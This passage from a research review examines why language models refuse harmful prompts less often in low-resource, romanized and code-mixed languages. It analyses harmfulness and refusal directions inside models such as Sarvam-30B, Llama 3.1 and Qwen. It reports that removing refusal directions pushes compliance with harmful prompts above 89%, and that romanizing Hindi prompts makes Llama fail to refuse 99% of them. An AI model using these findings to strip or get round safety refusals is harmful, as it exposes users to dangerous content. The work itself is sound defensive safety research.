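Other repairs are also designed to use a harm signal the model already has. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, found that amplifying the neurons involved in English safety reduced harmful answers in several other languages. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together. Neither approach is likely to help much if the model lacks that signal.

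### Detection and refusal in different layers

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced the steps between detection and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful prompts, each with a closely matched harmless one, in English and five Indian languages.

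The model's middle layers represented harm in much the same way in every language. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The researchers also calculated a refusal direction from the difference between refused and answered prompts. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10, and the change associated with refusal was largest in the last layers.

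Perpendicular directions can still be causally connected, because a later layer can take a signal in one direction as input and produce output in another. That seems to happen here. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction once, its effect faded within about two layers. When they added it at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

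They also tried changing the late layers directly. The table gives the share of previously answered harmful prompts that the model refused after this change. It also gives the model's perplexity on ordinary English text as a ratio to the unmodified model's, so 1.00 means perplexity stayed the same.

| Change in the last layer | Harmful prompts now refused | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the output of the attention block, which opposed refusal | 54% | 1.09 |
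| Double the output of the expert block, which promoted refusal | 50%, from six prompts, with degraded text | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the expert shared by all tokens | 0% | 23.7 |

Weakening the part that opposed refusal was much less disruptive than strengthening the part that promoted it. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar arrangement, but strengthening its expert block raised refusals only to 59% before the text broke down. Qwen3 was also not running as a reasoning model, so its results can't confirm the finding that refusal develops over many steps of generation.

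Kompella and Mahajan's results suggest that weaker detection contributes to the safety gap, although they conclude that the gap is not a detection failure. The difference between harmful and harmless activations measured 37.4 units in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and strengthening the harm signal restored most refusals. The experts most closely associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but hardly at all at the last layer. This could help explain why the same signal leads to refusal in one language and not another, though they did not test whether it causes the gap.

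### Languages in which the signal is weak

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a direction calculated from English prompts controlled refusal in 13 other languages. They concluded that safety failures persist because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which is the explanation Aziz and colleagues dispute. Wang and colleagues calculated their "refusal direction" from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which is nearly how Aziz and colleagues calculated their "harmfulness direction", so the two findings are more similar than the names suggest.

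Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to prompts in its own group and b its average distance to prompts in the other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all prompts, so it is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Yet it complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, so weak separation by this measure can't fully explain why it complies.

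In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the work on Qwen2.5 14B with three languages that Wang and colleagues had not included. Compliance here means any answer a judge did not classify as a refusal, so it may include confused answers.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful prompts | Compliance after adding the English direction |
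|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |

Belarusian behaves much like a language with ordinary safety training and a slightly weak signal. In Bashkir and Tajik, the layer tested barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, as one would expect if the model often misses the harm. The English direction still restored more than half of the refusals, but adding a direction to every prompt can cause refusals even when the model hasn't recognized any harm.

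Ivanova also removed each language's direction to see whether refusals disappeared in the other languages. Removing the English or Belarusian direction raised compliance to at least 89% in all four languages. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

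Measuring at only one layer can also miss a signal that exists at another. Ivanova's main comparison used layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25.

### Where the studies disagree

Ifebi and colleagues sorted failures in three small models into three types. In an upstream failure, the harm signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. In a downstream failure, the signal is strong enough but the model still doesn't refuse. In a mixed failure, both the harm signal and the refusal signal are weak. Nearly all the failures were mixed, a few in the lowest-resource languages were upstream, and none were purely downstream. By contrast, both Aziz and colleagues and Kompella and Mahajan place most of the problem after the model has detected the harm.

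Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers classify a weak signal. When a harmful prompt scores lower than normal but still higher than harmless prompts, some researchers count it as recognized, while others count it as poorly recognized because the score is too low to cause refusal. Ifebi and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues, and Kompella and Mahajan all found languages in which the signal was present but weaker than in English.

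The results for Yoruba conflict more directly. Aziz and colleagues found AUC far above chance even in the weakest low-resource language. Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers directly on Yoruba activations, and in late layers these did little better than guessing. The prompts may explain the difference, because Ifebi and colleagues used pairs that differ only in the harmful phrase, so a classifier could not rely on topic or style. Aziz and colleagues also measured a middle layer, where the signal may be stronger. A fair comparison would use matched pairs and the same layers in both methods.

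The studies also disagree about whether languages share one representation of harm. Ifebi and colleagues report angles of 40 to 65 degrees between the harmfulness subspaces of English and other high-resource languages, and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource ones. The cosine of 0.90 in Sarvam-30B corresponds to about 26 degrees, but Sarvam's developers built the model for the languages in the test. Ifebi and colleagues also used a different method, comparing the weights of trained classifiers, which can vary more from sample to sample than differences between averages.

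### Few measurements on mixed or romanized text

*Minionese* tests mixed and romanized prompts, but all its measurements of harmfulness inside the models use ordinary translations. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 15% of harmful prompts in Hindi and 99% when Ifebi and colleagues converted them to Latin letters. They infer from the models' answers that romanization destroys the harm signal before it can trigger refusal, and that code-switching instead disrupts the way the model identifies languages.

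Some of the romanization results are also hard to interpret. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change little except the accents. Yet the rate at which Qwen failed to refuse fell from 75% to zero.

The closest measurement on mixed text concerns truthfulness. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh trained classifiers on activations from Hindi or English questions to predict whether an answer was free of invented facts. On Hindi-English questions, the classifiers' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.99. But the mixed questions were altered copies of the Hindi ones, so the classifiers trained on Hindi had already seen the same questions in another form. One of the three models also answered fewer than 1% of the mixed questions accurately, so its AUC is based on very few accurate answers. The result makes it plausible that a signal of harm in the activations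 would also survive mixing, but the study didn't test this.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared how models represent the same text in two scripts, but did not look at harm. It used 30 Serbian sentences, which can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters without changing a word. Karne broke each activation into features, only a few of which are active at once. On average, the two versions of a sentence shared 58% of their active features, compared with 28% for unrelated sentences. This overlap between versions rose from 50% in the smallest Gemma model to 65% in the largest. However, both Serbian scripts have standard spelling, unlike romanized Hindi or Arabizi.

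Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied romanized Hindi and Arabizi in *The Latin Substrate*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the native and romanized versions of a sentence had similar activations in early layers and became easier to tell apart in later ones. A harm signal calculated in the middle layers might therefore carry over to romanized text better than the late steps that produce a refusal. If so, a model could detect the harm and still fail to refuse, but Gurgurov and colleagues measured which script the models used, not whether they refused.

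Aziz and colleagues also tested their intervention on one informal variety, colloquial Indonesian, together with formal Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. It raised refusals of harmful prompts from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model. These figures pool all five varieties and include no harmless prompts, so they provide little evidence about colloquial language in particular.

Behavioural evidence is ambiguous. Khullar and colleagues report that models often listed the correct symptoms from romanized health messages in their written reasoning but still chose the wrong label. On average, the models in *BanglaShield* gave appropriate answers to at least 31% of the unsafe romanized prompts despite labelling those prompts safe in a separate test. Some of these may be offensive prompts that deserve a helpful reply, but a model's label is clearly not a direct measure of what affects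 its answer. Banerjee and colleagues' saliency drift measures the influence of words in mixed prompts, not whether the model has represented the harm. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding can't explain harmful answers to mixed speech, but this doesn't establish what happens after a model has understood the request.

A direct test would take matched harmful and harmless requests in English, native script, romanized text and mixed text, and score them along the same harmfulness direction at several layers. Fluent speakers would sort the model's responses into refusals, harmful answers and deflections. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped only in romanized text, the model would need more training on such text. If the two sets of scores stayed separate but both fell, a new threshold might be enough. If romanization changed neither the separation nor the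 scores and the model still answered harmful requests, the fault would lie in the later steps that turn detection into refusal.
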